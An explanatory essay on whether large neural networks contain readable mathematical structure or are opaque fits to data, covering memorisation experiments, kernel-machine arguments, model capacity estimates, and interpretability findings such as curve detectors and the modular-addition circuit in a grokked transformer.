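# Do large neural networks hold readable mathematical structure, or are they opaque fits to data?

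## What a network's internal representation is, and what structure in it would mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output a label for the photograph or a guess at the next word. Engineers choose the general form of the function, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers inside it, which determine what it does. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or even trillions of these numbers, and anyone with the model's file can read them all. Researchers disagree about whether the numbers form an organisation that a person could find and describe, or are only a very good fit to the data. They disagree partly because people use the word "structure" for several different things.

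### Parameters, activations and vectors

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random. For a language model, the training procedure takes a snippet of text and has the network assign a probability to every possible next word. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable, a method called gradient descent. The procedure repeats these steps trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, and after that the parameters stay fixed.

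A trained network processes an input in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple further step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with each input even though the network's parameters, such as the weights, stay the same.

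A list of numbers is also a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a layer of n units as an n-dimensional space in which each input has a point. That point is the input's representation at that layer. A direction in the space is a fixed combination of activations, such as twice the first plus half the third minus the seventh. If French texts score high on some direction and other texts score low, the network encodes the feature "this text is French" along that direction.

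Researchers can change these numbers as well as read them. In a causal intervention, they alter an activation or a weight and observe the effect on the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. When the researchers replaced the activations that represented Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The swap showed that the answer depended on the Texas activations, whereas reading them could have shown only that the network represented Texas.

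### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, layer ℓ does this:

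h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. The attention part of a layer moves information from one token's stream to another's. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on one token at a time and computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream vector and b₁ and b₂ are constants. The weights W₁ turn h into a longer list of numbers, σ acts on each entry of that list separately, and W₂ turns the result into a vector that the layer adds to the stream. The entries of the longer list are the neurons of a language model. A circuit is a set of connected parts, whether neurons, attention units or directions, that together carry out one identifiable computation.

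Many more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. This is one reason to expect superposition, in which the network stores many features along slightly overlapping directions.

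The individual numbers in the stream have no special status. Someone could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is no reason to expect the seventeenth number, for example, to mean anything, so researchers look for directions instead. The activation function σ, however, acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values would generally change the model's behaviour. This gives researchers at least some reason to treat a single neuron as a natural unit.

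### A table and a rule

A machine could add two digits from 0 to 9 by looking up the answer in a stored table of all 100 ordered pairs, or by following a stored procedure for adding. Either way, it would get all 100 pairs right, so checking its answers can't show which method it uses.

They differ in how much they must store and which sums they can answer. With p numbers there are p² pairs to add (Zhao 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*), so the table needs p² entries, while the rule remains one shared operation. A table for 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries. The machine with the small table can't answer 12 + 4, which isn't in its table.

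A network can work like a lookup table without containing anything that looks like one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "distributed lookup table" for a network that has spread the information it needs about its training pairs across its weights, with no general rule. The natural test is to keep some pairs out of training, say 30 of the 100, and see whether the network gets them right, since a general rule would cover pairs that a table leaves out. But passing this test doesn't prove that the network has learned a rule. The answer to 3 + 5 lies halfway between the answers to 3 + 4 and 3 + 6, so a network that only blends neighbouring entries would pass too.

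*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a system as having structure to the extent that the process behind it can be described in fewer bits than the observations themselves take up. The addition table has structure because one line of text generates all 100 entries, while a table of 100 random numbers has none. That structure belongs to addition, and the machine that stores the answers one by one doesn't use it. The paper therefore distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's own. "It adds the digits" meets the first standard for both machines, but it meets the second only for the machine that does add them.

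Real networks can also fall between the two. Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit exactly. The model is using neither one giant table nor the method children learn at school.

### Four things "structure" can mean

A researcher who reports structure inside a network may be making any of these claims:

1. **Decodable.** One can read some property of the input off the activations.
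2. **Mirrored.** Relations among the vectors match relations among the things they stand for.
3. **Used.** The network's own computation works on those relations.
4. **Statable.** A person can say briefly what the structure is.

A property can be decoded from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a network encodes each digit with ten activations, setting a different one to 1 for each digit and the rest to 0. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to sort the ten digits into a "yes" group and a "no" group, such as even against odd, or {0, 3, 4, 9} against the rest. A weighted sum of the ten activations can pick out any of them, so all 1,024 properties are decodable, though the network may depend on hardly any. A probe, which is a small separate model trained to read a property out of activations, shows only that the property is decodable.

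The same code mirrors almost nothing about numbers. Every digit sits equally far from every other, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 9. Now encode each digit a as f(a) = 2ᵃ instead. Then 3 becomes 8, 4 becomes 16, and 8 × 16 = 128, which is 2⁷, the code for 7. In general

f(a + b) = f(a) · f(b)

so adding two numbers and then encoding the sum gives the same result as encoding them first and multiplying the codes. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism, or structure-preserving map. The operation on the inside doesn't have to be the operation on the outside. Turning a dial by 18 degrees per unit would work as well: 54 degrees for 3 and 72 for 4 make 126, the turn for 7.

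The match is usually looser in language models. Williams discusses an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues took the vectors that several models produce for colour words and compared them with a standard set of coordinates for perceived colour. The two arrangements were modestly similar, but more so than chance would explain.

The equation is informative only when the operation on the codes, written as the dot, is fixed in advance and is simpler than the list of answers. If the dot may stand for any operation, the stored table satisfies the equation too, because f(a) · f(b) can be defined as "look up the answer for a and b, then encode it". Williams argues more generally that structural correspondences are everywhere, and that a theory that counted every one as a representation would make the notion of representation trivial.

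Structural representation therefore also requires the network to use the relations between its codes. A network could encode 3 as 8 and 4 as 16 but still find their sum in a stored table with a row for each code. The codes would mirror the relations between the numbers, but the network would not use that mirroring. In an example Williams borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, neurons in a brain differ slightly in colour, and some way of pairing them with objects may make the differences in hue match a relation among the objects. Nobody would say that the hues represent that relation, since nothing in the brain responds to them. Mallory makes this a requirement in *Formats of representation in large language models*. However many dimensions of structure a set of vectors has, it is a structural representation only if some computation acts directly on the relations between the vectors.

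Williams also asks that the match help explain why the system succeeds at its task. This test is harder for text-only models to pass, because their arrangement of colour words might match how people use those words, and match the colours themselves only as a by-product.

The right intervention can show whether the network uses the relations. If we overwrite the 8 with 32, the code for 5, while the network is computing 3 + 4, the answer changes from 7 to 9. This shows that the code matters. It also shows the network misrepresenting its input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding, count as a condition for representing anything. But it doesn't show that the network multiplies the codes, because a table with a row for each code would also give 9. Writing in 4,096 instead would test this, because 4,096 is 2¹² and isn't the code for any digit. A network that multiplies would get 65,536,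 or 2¹⁶, and answer 16, but the table has no row for 4,096.

Experiments on language models give less consistent results than this. Williams describes one by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who extracted the vector that a model added to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned China into Beijing and Somalia into Mogadishu, which suggests that the model relies on a relation between vectors, but adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

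### Structure that nobody can state

For the digits, the last of the four claims is easy to satisfy because each digit's code is a power of two and the network multiplies the codes. Suppose instead that there are 50,000 symbols, each standing for an amount of some quantity that people have no name for, and that a network has learned a code for each symbol and multiplies the codes to add the amounts. A researcher could read the amounts off the activations, confirm that the products are right, and overwrite codes to prove that the network multiplies them. The structure would be decodable, mirrored and used. It would also compress a table of 2.5 billion pairs into 50,000 numbers. Yet the researcher's account of it would consist of one sentence about multiplication and a list of 50,000 amounts of a quantity nobody can identify.

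Whether a representation is structured is therefore a separate question from whether people can interpret it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for language models in *Xeno-Interpretability*, arguing that researchers could locate a representation, map its geometry and manipulate it to change the model's behaviour without having a concept for what it represents. They acknowledge that whether trained models contain many such representations is an open empirical question. They also point out that most methods start from a property humans have already named, so the fact that the representations found so far look familiar is weak evidence that the rest would too.

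Size and missing labels can each make a model hard to understand, and neither problem is unique to neural networks. The forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* gives the example of a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, and either one can wet the pavement. Replacing the labels with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged, but a reader can no longer tell what the diagram is about. One commenter replied that size still matters, because a model with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000.

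Mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations, assumes that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. Finding structure in a network is not enough to show that this is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture, and think the field would be intractable if it were false.

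People who think large networks are unstructured fits expect to find something like the stored table, spread over enough weights to fit almost any data, with blending to fill the gaps between entries. People who think training builds readable structure expect to find the codes and the multiplication, and to be able to describe them. Others expect to find rules, but in partial and duplicate copies. Quanta Magazine reports a similar pattern in models where many separate clusters of components all do the same job.

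## The view that large networks are unstructured fits to their data

One argument that large networks merely store their data is that a model with enough adjustable parameters can match any set of answers, so a match is no evidence that the model has found a pattern in them. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly joked that with four parameters he could fit an elephant, and with a fifth he could make it wiggle its trunk. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* opens with this joke, then discusses networks with millions or billions of parameters.

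### Enough parameters to fit anything

A straight line has two parameters, its height and its slope, and some line passes through any two points that don't sit one above the other. A parabola has three parameters and can pass through any three such points. In general the curve

y = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … + cₙ₋₁xⁿ⁻¹

has n parameters and can pass through any n points. If someone replaced the heights of the points with random numbers, another choice of parameters would fit those just as exactly.

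Neural networks can do the same. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs on any n different inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. Their construction has three steps:

1. Use d weights to collapse each input to a single number, chosen so that no two inputs get the same number.
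2. Sort these numbers and give the network n neurons, each with a threshold just below one of them. A neuron outputs the amount by which the number exceeds its threshold, or zero if it doesn't.
3. Multiply each neuron's output by a weight and add up the results. Only the first neuron is active on the smallest number, so its weight alone sets that answer. The second neuron switches on at the second number, and its weight corrects whatever the first neuron produces there. Each later neuron corrects one more answer.

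Suppose three inputs collapse to 1, 3 and 5, the thresholds are 0, 2 and 4, and the answers should be 7, 1 and 4. The weights 7, −20 and 29 produce these answers. For the input at 5, for example, the network computes 7 × 5 − 20 × 3 + 29 × 1 = 4. Three other answers would need different weights, but the same procedure would find them. The network is in effect a lookup table, and it is useless between its entries, where it gives 14 for an input at 2 and −12 for an input at 4.

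### The random-label experiment

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one copy of a network on the true labels and another, with the same training settings, after replacing every training label with a random one. The network had 1,649,402 weights, about 16 times the 102,352 that the proof's construction would need for this many images.

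| Labels used in training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would get 10 per cent of the new images right. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the second network must have stored the labels for 50,000 pictures. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. Networks also fitted the labels when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. A larger network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on more than a million randomly labelled images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

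Engineers usually take precautions against memorising, such as penalising large weights or training the network on randomly cropped versions of each picture, but these don't explain the difference between the two rows. The network got 89.05 per cent of new images right with both precautions and 85.75 per cent with neither, and it could fit random labels perfectly even with the penalty on large weights. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence of structure.

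The 85.75 per cent on new images looks like better evidence, but a method that blends stored answers can also do well on new data. Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, describes one that finds the k training examples nearest to a new point and averages their labels. The i-th nearest example, at distance rᵢ, gets the weight

log(rₖ₊₁ / rᵢ)

As the new point approaches a stored example, rᵢ shrinks towards zero and that example's weight grows without limit. The method therefore reproduces every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. It still generalises, although it learns no representation. As the training set grows, its error on a broad class of problems approaches the lowest that any method could achieve.

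Blending of this kind needs a very large amount of data. Mitra estimates that 90 per cent accuracy would take about 10⁶ examples if the inputs really vary along only ten dimensions, and the same formula gives 10¹¹ for twenty. Blending could therefore explain the success of image networks only if natural photographs vary in far fewer ways than their thousands of pixel values allow. It also fails outside the range of the stored examples, where there is nothing to blend.

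### Direct fit

In *Direct-fit to nature*, the neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) theorize that brains and artificial networks both work by interpolation. On their account, learning is a blind fitting process, like evolution by natural selection, and a network handles new cases by interpolating between the examples it learned from. They distinguish this "direct fit" from "explosive overfit", where a model matches its training points but strays wildly elsewhere, like the three-neuron network above.

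Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5, then tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Inside the training range, it did as well as the sine formula, which has a single free parameter. Outside that range, its predictions failed. The researchers then replaced the wave beyond the original range with a random walk, a curve that has no formula, and trained the same kind of network on 30,000 points from the whole range. It fitted that curve too. Someone who searched the first network for a sine wave might find something like one, but the researchers consider it a by-product of the data.

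Hasson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to face recognition. FaceNet, a network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, recognises people who weren't in its training set. They attribute this to the density and variety of the training images, and expect that it would do worse on East Asian faces if it had been trained only on Western ones. They explain the random-label result similarly: interpolation works with true labels because similar pictures tend to have related answers in an orderly world, a pattern that random labels lack.

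The sine experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Infinitely many curves match a sine wave between −5 and 5 but differ outside that range, and the training data didn't determine which of them the network should learn. Also, a network made of neurons like those in Zhang and colleagues' construction can only produce a curve with a finite number of straight pieces, so it couldn't follow a sine wave forever, whatever it had learned. The experiment shows that a network can interpolate well without learning the general rule, but other networks trained on other problems might still learn one.

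Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, extend the theory to large language models. They distinguish a rule, which is compact, symbolic and meant to hold beyond experience, from a convention, which is a complex statistical regularity in behaviour. For example, English speakers say "he drove her crazy" but not "he drove her sad", although "he made her sad" is fine. They think a language model encodes the whole pattern of usage rather than the short rule a linguist might look for, and treats regular past tenses the same way as irregular ones.

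They accept that a language model's vectors have a rich geometry, that researchers can approximately recover a sentence's grammatical tree from it, and that the model relies on it to interpret words in new contexts. In terms of the four claims about structure, they accept that much of the structure is decodable and mirrors relations in language, and that the model uses the distances and directions between its vectors. They deny that the model computes with the rules linguists write down, and point to attention units that seem to pick out a verb's direct object but also respond to whether that object makes sense. They also reject the label "black box" because researchers can inspect everything inside the model.

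Language models work with continuous vectors and matrix arithmetic, where a symbolic system would manipulate discrete symbols. Part of the argument for this view rests on that difference, but it doesn't settle whether a network has learned a rule. The machine that encodes 3 as 8 and 4 as 16 also only does arithmetic on ordinary numbers, and it follows the rule of addition exactly. Finding out whether a particular network has learned a rule requires examining what its weights compute.

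### Kernel machines and irreducible computation

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, offers a proof that seems to favour the stored table. A kernel machine, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains, handles a new input by comparing it with each of its training examples. In its simplest form it computes

y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

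where K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the new input x is to the training example xᵢ, and aᵢ determines how much that example counts.

Domingos showed that any model trained by gradient descent in sufficiently small steps ends up with an equation of this form. The proof follows the model's output on one new input while training proceeds. Each training example pushes the weights in the direction that reduces the error on that example. The same push shifts the output on the new input, by a lot if the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways and hardly at all if they don't. In symbols, the similarity at any moment is

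∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

where ∇y(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight changed slightly. Adding up these products over the whole course of training gives K(x, xᵢ). The final output is then the output of the untrained network plus one contribution from each training example. Domingos concludes that deep networks in effect memorise their data and match new inputs against it, and doubts that they discover new representations.

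The theorem is too general to support that conclusion, because it relates a network's answers to its training history without describing how the finished network computes them. It holds for the network trained on true labels and for the one trained on random labels, and it would also hold for a network that had learned to add by multiplying codes. That network's answer to 12 + 4 would still equal a sum of contributions from its training examples. The similarity measure K depends on everything the weights went through during training, so K would incorporate whatever the network learned about addition without making it explicit.

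Domingos also points out that the numbers aᵢ and b change with each new input, whereas they are fixed in an ordinary kernel machine. The proof requires very small steps, and it is not yet known whether the result extends to other variants of gradient descent.

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion by a different argument in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He links the success of machine learning to computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its outcome than to run all its steps. On this view, simple parts can already perform many complicated computations, and training selects one that happens to work. The publisher's description of Wolfram's book on the subject presents this as a reason some of the field's successes are hard to explain.

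A network that performs an irreducible computation could still have structure, but nobody could describe that structure briefly. Wolfram argues from deliberately minimal models, so it remains unclear how much of a large language model's computation is irreducible.

### What networks could do and what they do

A network that can memorise all its training data may still learn patterns in that data. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they randomised only some of the labels. The network fitted every label, including the random ones, but its accuracy on new images declined gradually as the share of random labels grew, and reached chance level only when nearly all of them were random. The same weights could hold both a general pattern and memorised exceptions to it.

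Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, explained why a simple type of network takes longer to learn random labels. They also derived a complexity measure that depends on the data but not on the size of the network. Unlike a parameter count, which is the same for true and random labels, this measure clearly separated the two on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

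Training also favours some exact fits over others. For example, a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can fit a single training example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 2, using the weights (1, 1) or (100, −98). On the slightly different input (1, 0.9), the first pair gives 1.9 and the second gives 11.8. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent always finds the first pair, because every step changes both weights by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues show that in linear models generally, gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

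This is a basic example of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on simpler solutions among all those that fit. It partly answers the elephant joke, since the fits that training finds are a small and unusual subset of the possible ones. But small weights are only a rough guide to good predictions. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, even though the size of the weights, measured as the square root of that sum, rose from about 220 to 390.

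Simplicity bias also helps explain double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak around the point where the model can first fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. On the textbook account, the largest models should do worst, because adding parameters eventually makes a model fit noise. A common explanation for the second fall is that a model at the peak has just enough parameters for an exact fit, so it has almost no choice of fits, and the one available may swing wildly between the data points. A larger model has many exact fits, and training can reach a smoother one.

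Compression turns the idea of simplicity into a guarantee. Suppose that someone can write down a trained network in C bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, in which no description is the beginning of another. If the network has error rate E on n independent training examples, then with at least 95 per cent probability its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

E + √((C ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

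The reasoning is that few networks have short descriptions, so it is very unlikely that any of them would fit a large body of data by luck.

With 50,000 training images, a network describable in 5,000 bits would have an error rate on new images at most 19 percentage points above its error rate on the training images. Ten-way random labels for those images contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them needs a description about that long, which is too long for the formula to guarantee anything. A description that lists all 1,649,402 weights at 32 bits each is also too long. The guarantee depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, whatever the size of its file. Good predictions don't prove that a model has compressed anything, though, because Mitra's nearest-neighbour method predicts well while storing all its data.

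### Whether a language model could be a lookup table

For large language models, a more direct test of the stored table is whether it would fit in the model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random strings of tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a string of 64 tokens carried 704. Since the strings had no pattern, a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The paper measured the amount memorised as the number of bits saved by using the model's predictions to write out the strings.

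As the number of training strings increased, the amount of data the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision didn't go into storing data.

Morris and colleagues mention a model from Meta's open Llama 3 family that has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

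8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

and its share for each training token would be

28.8 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.0019 bits

The model has room for one bit, or one yes-or-no answer, per 520 tokens of training data, which is roughly a page of text. Even if each token added only one bit of information beyond what the preceding text determined, the training data would contain about 520 times more information than the model could hold.

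The figure of 3.6 comes from models with at most 20 million parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range from earlier research at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in a similar test with random labels. The conclusion holds whichever figure is right, because the model takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk, or 256 billion bits, and even if every bit stored training text, there would be only 0.017 bits per token.

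The original counting argument also fails for this Llama model, which has 8 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues' construction needs about two weights for each answer, so fitting 15 trillion next-token answers would take about 30 trillion weights. The model has 1,875 training tokens per parameter, whereas image networks like the one in the CIFAR-10 experiment have more parameters than training examples.

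The model therefore cannot be a pure lookup table of its training data. With 28.8 billion bits of capacity, it could still store some passages word for word, particularly ones that occur many times, but for most of its predictions it must rely on regularities that many pieces of text share. Morris and colleagues observed this shift from storing examples to using shared regularities in smaller models trained on real text with the duplicates removed. Error on new text peaked as the information in the training data approached the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room left to store examples separately has to share information between them, and they connect this with grokking, or delayed generalisation. With the largest datasets, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

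None of this shows that a person could read what the model has stored. The shared regularities might be the dense web of conventions that Nastase and colleagues describe, or a collection of separate shortcuts. At about a megabyte per book, their 28.8 billion bits would fill 3,600 books. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* contrasts AI models with the Hodgkin–Huxley theory of the nerve impulse, which needs four variables and is small enough for a scientist to keep in mind. An AI model doesn't have to be that small, so it can predict well with a description of the world that is far less compressed and far harder for people to follow.

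Stronger compression wouldn't necessarily help either. Compression software shortens a document by exploiting its repetitions, and the compressed file looks like random characters. The text is all there, but a reader needs to know the compression method to recover it.

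## The view that training produces readable structure

One way to find out whether people can read what a network has stored is to pick a network and study its neurons and weights one at a time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this with InceptionV1, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. After thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, they made three claims about neural networks in general:

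1. **Features.** The basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions in its activations and often to single neurons. People can study and understand them.
2. **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

They called these claims speculative and compared them with three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still part of biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

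### Reading the weights of an image network

Their main example is a family of neurons called curve detectors, each of which responds to curved edges at a particular angle. The researchers ran several tests to check that these neurons respond to curves and not to something else that often accompanies them. They had a computer adjust an image until it activated a neuron as strongly as possible, and curves appeared. They also drew curves at many angles, and each neuron responded only to those near its own angle. The neurons did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew.

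The weights show how the neurons do this. A curve detector takes its input from simpler curve detectors at a 5 × 5 grid of positions. Its weights are positive at the positions along the curve and small or negative around it, so it adds up evidence for short pieces that together make a longer curve. Pieces that curve the opposite way reduce its activation. The researchers used this description to set all the weights by hand, and their handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones, which would be unlikely if the description had left out anything important. They don't understand the role of many smaller weights, though, and can't rule out that something other than curves occasionally activates the neurons.

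Another family of neurons responds where an image has fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody had expected these neurons, but after studying them the researchers could describe them in a sentence. Pierucci and colleagues' worry about starting from properties people can already name doesn't apply here, because the researchers started from the neurons.

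Later layers combine these simple features into complex ones. One circuit recognises dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways suppress each other over several layers, and then further neurons respond to heads facing either way. A cruder check for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement could have been enough. Arrangement also matters in car detection, where one neuron responds to windows above wheels.

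In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs, an example of superposition. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues consider such polysemantic neurons a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret them separately.

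They had less evidence for universality. They had found curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks, including some trained on photographs of places, but called this evidence anecdotal.

### Adding on a clock

The clearest case of readable structure is a network that adds numbers by adding angles, as on a clock dial. Each hour on a 12-hour clock takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is a full circle plus 60 degrees. The full circle brings the hand back to where it was, so the sum is at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which is five hours after 9 o'clock.

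Addition modulo 113 works like moving around a dial with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 more than 113, so the answer is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

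The network had roughly 226,000 weights, about 59 for each training pair, so it had plenty of room to store the answers. It received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 3 is next to 4. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed rise in 2022 and named it grokking.

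To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's algorithm from its weights. The network represents a number's position on a dial by two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. On the clock, these are how far up and how far right of the centre the hand points:

- 9 is at (0, −1)
- 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5)

Adding these coordinates wouldn't add the angles. The network instead uses two identities from school trigonometry, where A and B are the angles of the two numbers:

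cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 and 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is the position of 2.

The network must then turn this point into an answer. For every candidate answer, with angle C, it computes a score:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

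Cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at zero, so the score is highest when C matches the sum. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, has a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each have a score of 0.87, and 8, directly opposite, has a score of −1.

With 113 positions, a single dial would produce a near tie, because the closest wrong answer is about 3.2 degrees away and scores 0.998. The network avoids this by using five dials that turn at different speeds. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 positions on one dial and 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, which scores 1 on every dial for a total of 5. The wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 on the first dial, because it is 8 more than 37 and 8 × 14 is 112, one position short of a full turn. But 45 scores lower on the other dials, and its total is only 1.4. If all five dials count equally, no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

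Each part of this algorithm corresponds to a part of the network. The vectors for the input numbers contain the sines and cosines of A and B, the attention units and neurons combine them, and the output weights contain the sines and cosines of C.

### Testing the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network. They measured its error by the loss, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and 4.73 when it guesses evenly among 113 answers.

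For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula based on a single dial explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activation. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent from a tiny starting value, and accuracy didn't change.

They also broke the output scores down into waves of different frequencies, five of which correspond to the dials. Removing any one of those five raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The output weights use the neurons' activations along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each dial. Deleting the activations along those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

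The remaining 79 neurons don't fit the formulas as well, and the sum of the five scores leaves 5 per cent of the variation in the network's output unexplained. But the network did better without the unexplained part, so that part is probably noise and not a missing step in the method.

This network has structure in all four senses. Researchers can decode the dials from its activations, positions on the dials mirror the relations between numbers, the network computes with those positions, and its method can be written in a few lines of trigonometry. Nobody programmed the trigonometry into it, so it also shows that a network with room to memorise its data can still find an exact rule.

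Researchers have found similar methods in other small networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. Changing the weights confirmed that the network's accuracy depended on the algorithm's frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations. However, some networks learn a different algorithm for the same sum. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other kinds of modular arithmetic are harder to analyze exactly, because not all of them have a known formula to look for.

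### How the rule replaced the memorised answers

Nanda and colleagues repeated two of their tests throughout training to see when the algorithm appeared. In one, they kept only the five frequencies, which showed how well the algorithm could do alone. In the other, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which showed how well the network could do without the algorithm. They found three phases:

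1. **Memorisation (up to about 1,400 passes).** The network learned the training pairs and could answer them just as well without the five frequencies. It was in effect a lookup table.
2. **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Performance on both training pairs and new pairs barely changed. But the network did increasingly badly on the training pairs when the researchers removed the five frequencies, and increasingly well with those frequencies alone.
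3. **Clean-up (9,400 to 14,000).** The memorised answers disappeared, and the loss on new pairs suddenly dropped.

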